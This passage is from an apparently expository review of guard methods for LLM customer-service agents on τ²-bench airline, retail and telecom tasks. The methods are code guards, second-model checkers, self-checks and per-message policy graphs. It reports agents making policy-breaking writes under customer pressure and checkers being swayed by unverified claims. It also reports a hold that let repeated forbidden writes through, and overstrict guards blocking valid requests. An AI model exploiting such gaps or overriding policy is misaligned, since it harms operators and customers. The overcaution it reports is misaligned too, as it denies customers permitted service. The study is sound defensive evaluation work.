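5. **Filter.** The software drops any question that signals a violation on more than 10 percent of the logged calls to its tool.

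The airline policy produced 86 questions, 12 to 21 for each of the six write tools, and the filter dropped 17 of them. The telecom policy produced 75, and the filter dropped five.

At run time, a separate decision model called Kev-27B reads the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and returns a probability of "yes" for each question. It generates no text, so its answers come without written reasoning. To prepare the input, the software adds how far each date is from the current time and ranks lists of options, for example by price.

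Part of the cancellation list, in shortened form, looks like this:

| Question | Violation if | Passenger's case |
|---|---|---|
| Do tool results show that this reservation belongs to the customer? | No | Yes |
| Are all the flights still unflown? | No | Yes |
| Did the customer book within the last 24 hours? | No | No |
| Does at least one of the four grounds apply? | No | No |
| Did the customer request a cancellation and not merely ask about one? | No | Yes |
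| Did the agent list the details and get an explicit yes? | No | Yes |

The third question has the flat-list problem. Taken alone, it would flag every cancellation of an older booking, including the business passenger's. The Boolean rule fixes this by leaving out the questions about single grounds and keeping the fourth question in the table:

```
cancellation allowed =
      customer and reservation identified, record retrieved
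  AND no segment flown
  AND reason for cancelling obtained
  AND at least one ground applies
  AND customer requested it
  AND customer confirmed it
```

The instructions for this step told the model to join alternatives with "or". The model instead relied on a single question that already contained all four alternatives, so Kev has to test four facts at once and combine them itself. This matters little for the passenger, because the code can settle the same point from the record.

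### Mistakes in compiled rules

A model that turns a policy into rules can make mistakes that a person reading the policy wouldn't. *NOMOS* found that 29 of 79 candidate rules for the τ²-bench airline policy named real tools but could not work as written. One candidate rule for the retail policy was meant to make agents authenticate customers first, but it blocked every tool until they had done so, including the two lookup tools used for authentication, so no conversation could have got past it.

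Other rules run without errors but have the wrong meaning. A telecom clause requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they make sense. *NOMOS* exposed the mistake by replaying the rule on old transcripts. In successful runs, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

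JevAct's filter works in a similar way but ignores whether the old runs succeeded. It drops questions that often signal a violation, on the assumption that real violations are rare and such questions must be faulty. If an agent often breaks a rule, the filter drops the question that would have caught it. *NOMOS* found violations in 66.3 percent of one small agent's airline write calls, or 36.8 percent under a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule. With logs like those, a 10 percent limit could easily remove the question about whether the customer explicitly said yes.

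Compiled questions are also ambiguous wherever the policy is. Cao points out that the cancellation clause doesn't specify when the 24 hours start, or whether a "business flight" is one originally booked in business or one currently in business. A check that reads the current cabin from the record would allow the upgrade-then-cancel route described earlier. The policy also doesn't make clear whether the four grounds limit cancellation itself or only the refund, and GPT-5 interpreted the policy both ways in different attempts at the same task.

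A compiled rule applies the same reading of a policy in every conversation, which an operator would want. But if a benchmark's answer key follows a different reading, the rule can make an agent fail every time instead of occasionally. Cao found seven airline tasks that depend on clauses with more than one defensible reading. Three models averaged 37 percent on those tasks and 51 percent on the others.

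### A cancellation passing through the gate

Suppose the agent has given in to the passenger, who has confirmed the cancellation. JevAct then works as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent produces the cancellation call, and the software holds it back.
2. **Check.** The code reads the reservation record, works out that the passenger booked almost 124 hours ago, and finds an economy cabin, no insurance and no cancellation by the airline. It reports a violation. Kev answers the questions, and the software evaluates the Boolean rule.
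3. **Flag.** The software returns the call to the agent with feedback that names the failed conditions.
4. **Revise.** The agent can explain the refusal to the passenger or propose a different write call, which goes through the same check.
5. **Commit.** The agent has at most two revisions before the loop commits to an action.

The passenger's story about an earlier representative could still sway Kev, which reads the whole conversation, but it can't affect the code, which reads only tool results and the proposed call.

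The software treats an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less, a threshold that favours letting calls through. If Kev gave a probability of 0.10 that one of the grounds applies, the rule would count the condition as met, and only the code would stop the cancellation. Shoham and colleagues labelled 260 airline write calls as right or wrong, and Kev-27B flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and only two of the 159 right ones.

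### Results in airline and telecom

Shoham and colleagues ran each task three times with and without JevAct. The agents without it used ReAct, the loop of written thoughts and actions described earlier. The pass^3 scores in percent were:

| Agent's model | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 → 46.0 | 11.4 → 17.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | — | 19.3 → 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 → 76.0 | 39.5 → 80.7 |
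| Claude Opus 5.5 | — | 74.6 → 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0 → 44.0 | 28.1 → 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0 → 50.0 | 28.9 → 51.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 → 76.0 | 57.9 → 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0 → 66.0 | 53.5 → 68.4 |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed five more and gpt-oss-120b four more. The other four models gained or lost one or two, which could be chance. JevAct also had little to correct in the stronger agents. It returned 0.39 proposals per run to GPT-4.1 and 0.36 to gpt-oss-120b, but 0.08 to Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 to Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen3.8-27B rate amounts to four or five proposals in 150 runs.

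The telecom gains are much larger, but they are weaker evidence for checklists before write calls. In telecom, JevAct has a second checklist for when the agent is about to hand the customer to a human or give up. It lists the troubleshooting steps the policy requires first, and the software sends the agent back if one hasn't been done. This addresses agents that stop too early, which is a different problem from agents that cancel tickets they shouldn't.

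In a replay of 609 such moments, the second checklist caught 319 of 533 required fixes that were still undone. It also flagged 193 of 245 fixes that the task didn't need. These false alarms usually do little harm in telecom, where the agent only has to check one more phone setting, but a check before a write call would be useless if it were wrong this often.

The size of the telecom gain is also uncertain. When a smaller judge, Kev-9B, replaced Kev-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass^3 score rose from 68.4 to 94.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 80.7 to 97.4 percent. But the two judges had agreed on 97 percent of the replayed decisions, and Shoham and colleagues found no sign that the smaller one judged better, so something other than the quality of the checks must have raised the scores. The researchers also revised the telecom checklist after reviewing results, which may have fitted it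 to the test.

### The telecom gain and the simulated customer

When Shoham and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to play the telecom customer, the gain disappeared. Pass^3 changed by −1.8 points (95 percent confidence interval: −7.9 to +4.4).

Other studies confirm that the simulated customer strongly affects scores. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 83.3 to 96.5 percent in telecom and from 64 to 92 percent in airline. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), changing the simulator raised one model's retail score from 57.0 to 80.7 percent. These studies show that scores from different simulators aren't comparable. Shoham and colleagues' result is more damaging because the agents with and without JevAct faced the same simulator, and the difference between them still disappeared.

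A possible reason is that the telecom customer has to carry out the repairs. Jain and Sandhu describe a simulated customer who claimed to be switching off airplane mode but never did. Sending the agent back for more troubleshooting can't help if the customer doesn't follow the instructions. Shoham and colleagues do not show that this happened in their test.

The airline gain for GPT-4.1 held up better. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer, GPT-4.1's pass^3 score rose from 26.0 to 40.0 percent, slightly more than in the main test.

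### Code or questions

To separate the parts of the airline check, Shoham and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 once on each task in several configurations:

| Configuration | Success (%) | Flags per task |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50.0 | — |
| Code and Kev-27B's questions | 72.0 | 0.38 |
| Code alone | 68.0 | 0.28 |
| Kev-27B's questions alone | 57.1 | 0.29 |
| Code and Kev-9B's questions | 58.0 | 0.22 |
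| Code and Kev-27B's questions, one revision at most | 68.0 | 0.32 |
| Every write call flagged once | 50.0 | 1.00 |

The code alone produced most of the improvement. It raised the score by 18 points, or nine of the 50 tasks, and adding the questions brought two more. But single runs are noisy. For example, the Kev-9B configuration in the table includes the same code but scored ten points lower than the code alone. The full check's gain was also smaller over three runs, where GPT-4.1 averaged 65.3 percent with it and 52.0 percent without.

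Results with the smallest judge, Kev-0.8B, are better evidence that the code matters. At the normal threshold, this judge flagged none of the 101 wrong calls in the labelled set, so its answers are unlikely to have stopped many wrong calls in the airline tasks. Yet with this judge and the usual code, GPT-4.1 solved 66.0 percent of those tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 68.7 percent, compared with roughly 53 and 55 percent without JevAct. The code probably accounts for most of that difference.

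Checking conditions in code makes sense for the airline policy, where many decisions depend on dates, cabins, membership levels and sums. Code can check whether a passenger booked more than 24 hours ago without any interpretation, but an operator still needs a model for questions about the conversation, such as whether "fine, whatever" counts as an explicit yes.

### The content of the check or only the pause

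A flag gives the agent a second chance to decide, which might help even if the check itself is useless. Shoham and colleagues tested this by flagging every write call once without checking it. In the single-run test, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent with these flags, the same as with no checks.

They repeated the comparison with three runs per task and gpt-oss-120b as the customer. Having GPT-4.1 take a second look at every call raised its pass^3 score only from 26.0 to 28.0 percent, while the full check raised it to 40.0 percent. The confidence interval for the full check's gain runs from 2 to 26 points, so the true gain could be as small as one task. Still, both tests suggest that GPT-4.1 needs to be told what is wrong with its call.

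The result was different when gpt-oss-120b was the agent. The full check raised its pass^3 score from 32.0 to 42.0 percent, but the indiscriminate second look did just as well, and so did flags raised at random as often as the full check raised them. For this agent, there is no evidence that the 86 questions and the code added anything beyond the interruption.

One explanation is that gpt-oss-120b has built-in reasoning and reconsiders its decision whenever a call returns, while GPT-4.1 has none and tends to repeat its decision unless the feedback includes a reason to change it. Two models are too few to test this idea. If it is right, compiled checklists will help current agents least, because nearly all of them reason before they act.

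JevAct also produced gains without policy questions on BFCL, a general tool-use benchmark. BFCL has no written policy, so JevAct used the same fixed questions on every task. All nine agents improved on pass^3, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

### Valid calls blocked and wrong calls missed

A check can fail because its input omits the relevant part of the record. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a pre-write check that cut off every tool result after 800 characters. More than half of the retail results were longer than that. In one case, the order's status came at character 950, so the check rejected a valid call. In another, the agent gave up on a permitted write after a false rejection.

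JevAct's judges read longer inputs, but the smaller ones perform poorly on them. The smaller Kev models had been validated by their developers on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, and 41 percent of the write checks in the airline domain were longer than that. Of the 32 wrong calls labelled among these longer inputs, Kev-9B caught two and Kev-27B caught 11. The judge is therefore likely to be least reliable in long conversations with insistent passengers, where it is most needed.

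A call can satisfy the whole checklist and still be wrong. Of the 101 wrong calls in the labelled set, 42 passed every compiled question, so even a judge that answered every question perfectly would have missed them. Shoham and colleagues explain that the questions encode the policy, not the customer's request. The drafting instructions did call for questions about what the customer wants, and the cancellation list has one, but a list written in advance can't contain the details of a particular conversation.

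A business passenger, for instance, might ask to move a flight to another day and to cancel only if no seat is available. An agent that cancels without searching for seats breaks no cancellation rule. If the passenger said yes to a summary that left out the search, the agent also meets the checklist's confirmation requirement. The pre-write prompt in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* addresses this gap by drawing the agent's attention to the customer's other requests.

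## Self-check, second model or code

A model or a program can go through a checklist before a write call. The model can be the service agent itself or a second model that took no part in the conversation. The choice matters because an agent that has wrongly agreed to cancel a passenger's ticket may not notice its mistake.

### A second model reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard* puts a second model call between the agent and the booking software. When the agent proposes to cancel the passenger's ticket, the check runs like this:

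1. The software holds the cancellation call back. Read calls go straight through.
2. The second model receives the proposed call, the full policy, a checklist for the cancellation tool, and the conversation so far, including tool results.
3. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call.
4. If it blocks the call, the software gives the agent one to three sentences of advice, and the agent can correct its mistake.

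For the passenger, the second model's output might look like this:

```
Reservation retrieved: MET
No segment flown: MET
At least one of the four grounds applies: NOT MET
  (booked 10 May, flight on schedule, economy, no insurance)
Explicit yes from the customer: MET
Verdict: BLOCK
Advice: No ground for cancelling applies to this reservation.
Explain this to the passenger and do not cancel.
```

Under its prompt, the second model should trust only values that a tool result confirms, so the story about an earlier representative shouldn't count. It should also treat the checklist as a guide to the policy, and not block an action over an unmet item that the policy doesn't require in that case. This lets a business passenger with an old booking through.

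### The same check by the agent itself

*PolicyGuard* also tested a self-check. The software returned each proposed write to the agent, together with the same policy and checklist, and had the agent review the call. GPT 5.4 was both the agent and the separate checker, so a stronger model can't explain the difference between the two setups. The test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with four runs of each. The table gives pass^4 and the number of tasks that the agent got right in all four runs:

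| Check | pass^4 | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| Separate checker, policy only | 0.48 | 22 | 2 |
| Self-check, policy and checklist | 0.50 | 20 | 5 |
| Separate checker, policy and checklist | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |

The self-check helped the agent pass two more refusal tasks, and the separate checker helped it pass six more. Neither helped it pass more action tasks, so the whole benefit came from stopping writes that the policy forbids.

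At least two things could explain why the separate checker did better. It didn't propose the call, so it may judge the call more critically. It also has a veto, whereas an agent that reviews its own call can still go ahead. A self-check in which any "not met" automatically blocked the call would help to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one. The gap between the two methods is also only four tasks, measured with one model and one version of the self-check.

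An older test found a similarly small benefit from self-checks. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) showed an agent the policy again before each action and asked it to reconsider. They ran 22 airline refusal tasks ten times each. The agent got five tasks right in all ten runs without the reminder and six with it.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that follows the policy in its prompt with a setup that adds a separately trained guard model. With the guard, attempts to make the agent break policy succeeded 40 to 44 percent less often, and the guard also rejected fewer harmless requests.

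But adding a second model doesn't guarantee an improvement. The separate checker without the checklist scored slightly below the self-check with it, and it made the agent fail three of its five action tasks. The second model in Mishra and colleagues' self-reflection setup didn't improve consistency either.

### Other agents and other domains

*PolicyGuard* repeated the airline test with two more agents, using each agent's own model as its checker. The results without and with the separate checker were:

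| Agent | pass^4 | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 → 0.60 | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

With the checker, all three agents got every refusal task right in all four runs. Across the three agents, the improvement on refusal tasks is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the change on action tasks is not (p = 0.56). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve, so the researchers ran each of its tasks four more times. Over the eight runs, its average success rate was 4 percentage points higher with the checker than without it (95 percent confidence interval, 0.5 to 7.5).

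With the checker, Gemini became more consistent but no more successful on average. Its pass^1 was 0.70 without the checker and just under 0.70 with it. The checker stopped occasional failures on refusal tasks, but the agent began failing some action tasks that it had always completed without it.

In the other two domains, the checker made almost no difference. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom, which is one more task out of 114 in each. *PolicyGuard* counts only seven refusal tasks in retail, and the agent already got six of them right every time. In telecom, the checker looks only at the agent's write calls and not at the repairs customers make on their own phones, which probably explains much of the result.

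### Why the checker needs the conversation

To find out how much the dialogue matters, the researchers removed the agent's and customer's messages from the checker's input, leaving the policy, tool calls and tool results. They tested this on the version without a checklist. The agent succeeded in 26 percent of its action-task runs with the messages and in none of the 104 runs without them, because the checker let no legitimate write through.

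The airline requires an explicit yes before a write, and that yes is in the messages. A checker that can't see the messages has to treat every write as unconfirmed. Success on refusal tasks rose from 95.8 to 99.0 percent of runs, because blocking every write is correct on those tasks.

*PolicyGuard* supports this with a general argument. Suppose two conversations end in identical calls to cancel the same reservation, but the customer agreed to the cancellation in the first and only asked what it would involve in the second. The call is right only in the first case. A checker that sees only the call must give the same verdict in both cases, so it must get one wrong. More computation or a better model can't help, because the input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the cases.

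The paper also calculates the size of this error. Let Y be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be the call, H the conversation before it, and p the probability that the call complies given both. A checker that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1. The lowest possible average squared error is

min E[(Y − g(A))²] = E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full conversation. The second is the extra error from leaving the conversation out. It is zero only if every conversation that leads to the same call gives the same probability of compliance. If half of all identical cancellation calls follow a yes and half don't, p is 1 or 0 and the first term is zero. The best score a checker can give without the conversation is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25.

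This argument applies in full only to a checker whose sole input is the tool call. A program that also looks up the reservation can check most of the cancellation rule without reading any messages, but it can't check whether the customer said yes.

### Mistakes the second model still makes

Giving the checker the whole conversation also exposes it to the customer's claims. In a variation of the test, the simulated customer told GPT 5.4 that a supervisor named Mark had approved the request by phone, much as the passenger cites an earlier representative. Without a checker, the agent got 18 of the 24 refusal tasks right every time, the same as in the original test. With the checker, it got 21 right every time, down from 24. The checker still helped, but the instruction to trust only tool results did not fully protect it from the customer's claim.

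The checker can also accept the agent's claims without evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once wrote that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and its checker approved the call although no tool result supported this. Gemini's checker accepted a flight that did not exist on the requested date. Both checks failed, but the tasks still succeeded because the booking software rejected the calls.

On some action tasks, the checker was too strict. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead," and Gemini's checker blocked the write because the reply wasn't the literal word "yes". In another task, it required a formal offer of insurance, with costs and benefits, after the customer had already declined insurance. Gemini completed both tasks in all four runs without a checker, but with the checker it completed the first task once and the second twice.

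Some of this strictness came from the checklist, which GPT 5.4 had written and a model had reviewed. The researchers compared the checklist with the policy by hand and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly. It omitted the rule against changing cabins after the passenger has flown a segment, and it listed a free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. The checker also had the original policy, so it could correct such errors, but it would not necessarily do so.

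### Guards written as code

ToolGuard, built by Zwerdling and colleagues, turns a policy into programs before any customer arrives. A model first assigns the rules to tools and writes example requests that comply with or violate the rules. ToolGuard then writes a guard for each tool and repairs the code until it passes tests based on those examples or the attempts run out. When the agent later calls a tool, the matching guard runs first. If the guard finds a violation, it returns an explanation and the agent has to revise its plan.

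The translation isn't fully reliable. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests of their own for the finished guards. Guards from the best model passed 82 percent of these tests on average when people had assigned the rules to tools, and 75 percent when a model had.

The guards nevertheless did much better than the self-check on the 22 refusal tasks. With the guards, the agent got 11 tasks right in all ten runs, compared with six with the self-check and five with no check. But because the test included only refusal tasks, it couldn't measure how often the guards blocked permitted writes.

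*PolicyGuard* later ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks, with people's assignment of rules to tools and code by GPT 5.4. The results without and with the guards were:

| Agent | pass^4 | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.58 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 → 0.44 | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 |

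With the guards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained one refusal task and lost eight action tasks. The guards blocked 78.5 percent of its attempted writes, compared with 37.1 percent for the separate checker. *PolicyGuard* attributes part of the loss to the guards' fixed error messages, after which agents tended to retry blindly, while the separate checker's advice identified the missing step. GPT 5.4 had far fewer action tasks to lose because it consistently completed only five without the guards.

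These results come from the developers of a competing method, and the papers disagree about whether ToolGuard's guards can use the chat history. *PolicyGuard* says they have no access to it, but Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the guards' inputs, and *PolicyGuide* also says they can use it. The guards do read records, since *PolicyGuard* estimates that they made about seven to nine extra read calls in a typical action-task run. The poor scores therefore show that this set of guards blocked too much, but not that all guards written in code do.

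Operators can already try this approach in Langflow, a tool that developers use to build agents. Its documentation page *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that uses ToolGuard to generate guard code from written policies and run that code before tool calls.

### A single rule enforced at the write tool

A much simpler guard avoided losing valid writes. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks from an extension of τ-bench. They wanted to stop agents from changing records before verifying the customer's identity.

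They first built the rule into a state machine, a program that moves the agent through phases such as greeting, verification and execution. If the agent reached the execution phase without verifying the customer, the program sent it back. But the program sometimes assigned the wrong phase, and a write in another phase could bypass the rule.

The researchers then removed the phases and put the rule in front of the write tools. The software intercepted every write until it had seen a successful verification call, and asked the agent to verify the customer first. Lim and colleagues call this a precondition gate. With a DeepSeek model, the results were:

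| Setup | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Precondition gate | 0.0% | 49.0% |

None of the 467 write calls ran before verification. The small rise in tasks solved is within the normal variation between runs, so the gate preserved success but did not improve it. The agent's cost per task more than doubled.

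Only about four tasks had an unauthorized write without the gate, so there was little to prevent. Claude Haiku 4.5 made such writes in 41.7 percent of tasks. Written instructions in its prompt reduced this to 15.6 percent, but also lowered its success rate from 25.0 to 15.6 percent. The gate was not tested on Claude Haiku 4.5, where there were far more unauthorized writes to prevent.

The rule suits code because the software only has to check its own log for an earlier event, without interpreting the policy or the customer's words.

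### Rules that use up a confirmation

*NOMOS* applies the same idea to a whole policy. A model matches each sentence of the policy to conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared, and the software discards or repairs rules that can't work. Ten rules remained for the airline, including one for the passenger's case:

```
Condition: no ground for cancelling applies
Effect:    block the call while this is true
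Guards:    the cancellation tool
```

The gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's messages, not the agent's claims. It doesn't look up records itself, and when a fact is missing, a rule of this type lets the call through. An agent that tried to cancel without reading the reservation could therefore get past it. ToolGuard's programs avoid this weakness by fetching the record themselves. *NOMOS* has another type of rule, used for the customer's confirmation, that blocks a call until a condition is met.

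Each confirmation covers only one attempt, which prevents an agent from changing the details between attempts and relying on an old confirmation. In one conversation, a customer agreed to a booking, but the first call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked the second call because the first had already used the customer's confirmation. The drawback here was that the agent transferred the customer to a human instead of asking again.

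The airline policy doesn't clearly say whether a customer's single yes can cover several writes that the agent has announced together. *NOMOS* replayed its rules on successful runs made without the gate, and the rules refused 109 calls. A judge model considered 57 of those calls permissible. The rules had refused 48 of the 57 only because the customer's yes had already covered an earlier write.

With a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent, the gate had these effects:

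| Measure | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Write calls that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Tasks solved on one attempt | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Write calls made | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |

The change in retail tasks solved is not statistically significant. In airline, the gain on a single attempt isn't significant either, but the gains on pass^2 to pass^4 are. The airline agent also made only a third as many writes. The drop was even larger with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. Its success rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent, but it made only 28 writes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successes came from runs in which it changed nothing. The gate made this agent much safer, but its success rate is poor evidence that it could complete a permitted booking.

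Some refusals were plainly wrong. *NOMOS* turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight update tool for every basic economy ticket. But agents use the same tool to change cabins, which the policy allows, so the rule also prevents these passengers from upgrading and then cancelling.

*NOMOS* also compared its gate with a reconstruction of *PolicyGuard*'s checker on the airline tasks. The gate scored 47.6 percent on pass^1 and 32.0 percent on pass^5, and the checker scored 47.2 and 38.0 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant. A second model is only useful if it is good enough at reading the policy and the conversation. When a local model did the checking instead, pass^5 fell to 16.0 percent, below the 20.0 percent of an agent with no check at all. *PolicyGuard* found a smaller loss in its own test of a cheaper checker, where replacing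 GPT 5.4 with GPT 5.4-mini lowered pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.52.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used it to guard the agent's calls. They tested the guard on τ²-bench with five Qwen models. Unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean version of the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. Task success did not change significantly when the guard's feedback identified the broken rule. The guarantee covers only the Lean version of the policy, so a mistake in translating the original would carry over into the guard's decisions.

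### Which rules suit which checker

*PolicyGuard* classifies the 43 airline requirements by the information needed to check them. Fourteen need only the arguments of the tool call, and another ten also need a record but no dialogue, so a program could check 24 of the 43. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said.

| Kind of rule | Airline example | Best checker |
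|---|---|---|
| Dates, amounts and limits | Did the passenger book within the last 24 hours? | Code |
| A required step that leaves a record | Did the agent retrieve the reservation? | Code |
| The meaning of a message | Does the customer's reply confirm this particular change? | Second model |
| A judgement about a reason | Does the insurance cover the reason the passenger gave? | Second model |
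| What to say or ask before any write | Has the customer asked for compensation, or should the agent not mention it? | The agent |

Code is the best choice for the passenger with the economy ticket, because it can decide all four grounds from the reservation record alone. This fits JevAct's airline test, where code produced most of the improvement. If the passenger had insurance, a second model would have to decide whether the stated reason counts as a health or weather reason.

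The agent still has to follow the rules that apply when there is no write call to check. A guard can block a wrong refund but can't undo the agent's promise to give it, as in LedgerAgent's tablet case. A checker can also do little to help the agent find the permitted actions and carry them out. GPT 5.4 completed only five of the 26 action tasks consistently, with or without the separate checker.

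An operator can run the code first and send the calls it allows to a second model. The code should then contain only unambiguous rules, because the second model never sees blocked calls and can't correct the code if it blocks a valid one.

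## When to check, and what it costs

A check just before the write call can still save the passenger's booking, but by then the agent may already have offered to cancel it and asked the passenger to confirm. An earlier check could also prevent the offer, but it would have to run more often because any message might contain the mistake.

Operators have four main choices:

| When the check runs | What it can catch | What it misses | What it adds |
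|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | A wrong message, read call or write call | Errors that the extra reasoning repeats | More reasoning or another model call at each step |
| At every customer message | Skipped steps and wrong plans, often before the agent acts on them | Errors between one customer message and the next | Roughly seven to eleven model calls per conversation, and a wait before each reply |
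| Before write calls | Forbidden writes and wrong details | False promises, bad instructions, permitted writes that the agent never proposes | One or two model calls, and more turns with the customer after a block |
| Only in conversations judged difficult | Whatever the stronger check catches | Every error in a conversation judged simple | A one-word classification per customer message, then the stronger check |

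### At every step

Forcing agents to think before every step mostly lowered scores, as described earlier. Studies that vary the amount of reasoning also provide little evidence for reasoning hard at every step.

*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Gemma 4 31B agent on 40 retail conversations from τ-bench, with either a short or a long reasoning allowance. The agent solved 28 with the short allowance throughout and 28 with the long one. The researchers also trained a small controller to choose between the two before each step. To create its training data, they had tasks completed twice from the same point, once with each allowance, and compared the final results. With the controller, the agent solved 29, which is no real difference.

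In *Ares*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a small model pick low, medium or high reasoning effort before each step. They trained it on successful high-effort runs, after finding the lowest effort that reliably led to the same action at each step. On τ-bench, the agent used 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens than with high effort throughout and did slightly better. Using low effort at every step reduced the performance of a gpt-oss-20b agent by nearly 20 percent. Some steps evidently need more reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show whether those are the steps where a policy rule decides the outcome.

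An operator can check rules that suit code, such as the passenger's 24-hour limit, at every step because the code runs quickly. The program in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) evaluated 43 rules before each tool call on τ²-bench in a median of 0.6 milliseconds, and in 1.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile.

### Before write calls

The second model in *PolicyGuard* checks only write calls, and it ran an average of 1.27 times per airline conversation when GPT 5.4 was the agent. It doesn't run if the agent refuses the passenger without proposing a cancellation.

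If the agent does give in, the check comes after the passenger accepts, and the agent has to withdraw an offer it has just made. Blocks also lengthen conversations about permitted requests. Conversations on action tasks were initially 18 to 23 turns long and grew by an average of 1.7 to 3.8 turns, depending on the model. Each block counts as a turn, so customers see somewhat fewer extra turns than these figures.

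This check does not examine read calls or promises, and it can't help an agent that goes wrong without proposing a write. This limitation matters little in the airline domain but a lot in telecom, where the check barely helped.

### At every customer message

*PolicyGuide*, from the same developers, moves the check forward in the conversation. It works like this:

1. Before any customer arrives, a model turns the policy into a graph. Each node is a step, such as identifying the customer, reading a record, getting a confirmation or choosing between branches. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127.
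2. When the customer sends a message, a separate checker reads the policy, the graph and the conversation before the agent responds.
3. For each open request, the checker starts from the position saved last time and moves forward until it finds a step that the conversation has not yet satisfied.
4. The software saves the new position and passes the agent an instruction for that step.
5. If the agent proposes a write that its position in the graph does not allow, the software holds the call back and runs the checker again.

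The customer's messages count as evidence of choices and consent, but not of eligibility. Suppose the agent has read the reservation and the passenger then mentions the earlier representative's approval. The checker's walk through the graph might look like this:

```
Customer identified?                yes
Reservation read?                   yes
Reason obtained?                    yes, change of plans
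Any segment flown?                  no, so continue
Any of the four grounds applies?    no, so take the refusal branch
Refusal explained?                  NOT YET (first unmet step)

Instruction: explain why the ticket does not qualify.
Do not offer to cancel it.
```

The checker does not run again when a tool result arrives, so an agent that looks up the reservation and replies in the same turn can still offer the cancellation. The checker will not detect this until the passenger answers.

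The hold on unauthorized writes is also weak. After the software blocks one, it allows further writes until the next customer message so that the agent can recover from the correction. An agent that ignores the correction can therefore cancel the passenger's ticket on its second attempt. In a stress test, the developers forced the agent to repeat a forbidden write immediately, and all 182 repeated calls went through.

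The developers tested both methods with GPT 5.4 as agent and checker, and ran each task four times. The pass^4 scores in percent were:

| Domain | No check | Before write calls | Every customer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecom | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

Of the 71 telecom action tasks, the agent completed three in all four runs without a check, two with the check before writes, and 39 with the check at every customer message.

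Telecom differs because so much of its policy sets an order of steps. A phone needs a working connection before mobile data can work, and it needs mobile data before picture messages can work. The agent has to diagnose each problem, talk the customer through a fix and test again, and it can do all of this without making a write call. By the developers' count, 27 of 50 telecom requirements make one step depend on the outcome of another, compared with two of 43 in airline and one of 28 in retail.

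*PolicyGuide* explains the difference with a general argument. Even a perfect checker can keep a procedure valid only if it runs before every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. If the agent tells a customer to reset the network settings before diagnosing the fault, a later check can block the next action, but the customer has already reset them. The argument also applies to checks at customer messages, which miss some of these points.

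On the airline tasks, checking at every message beat checking before writes by two tasks, which could easily be chance. With the check at every message, the agent consistently completed nine of the 26 action tasks instead of five, but it got 22 of the 24 refusal tasks right every time instead of all 24. For requests like the passenger's, checking before writes did at least as well.

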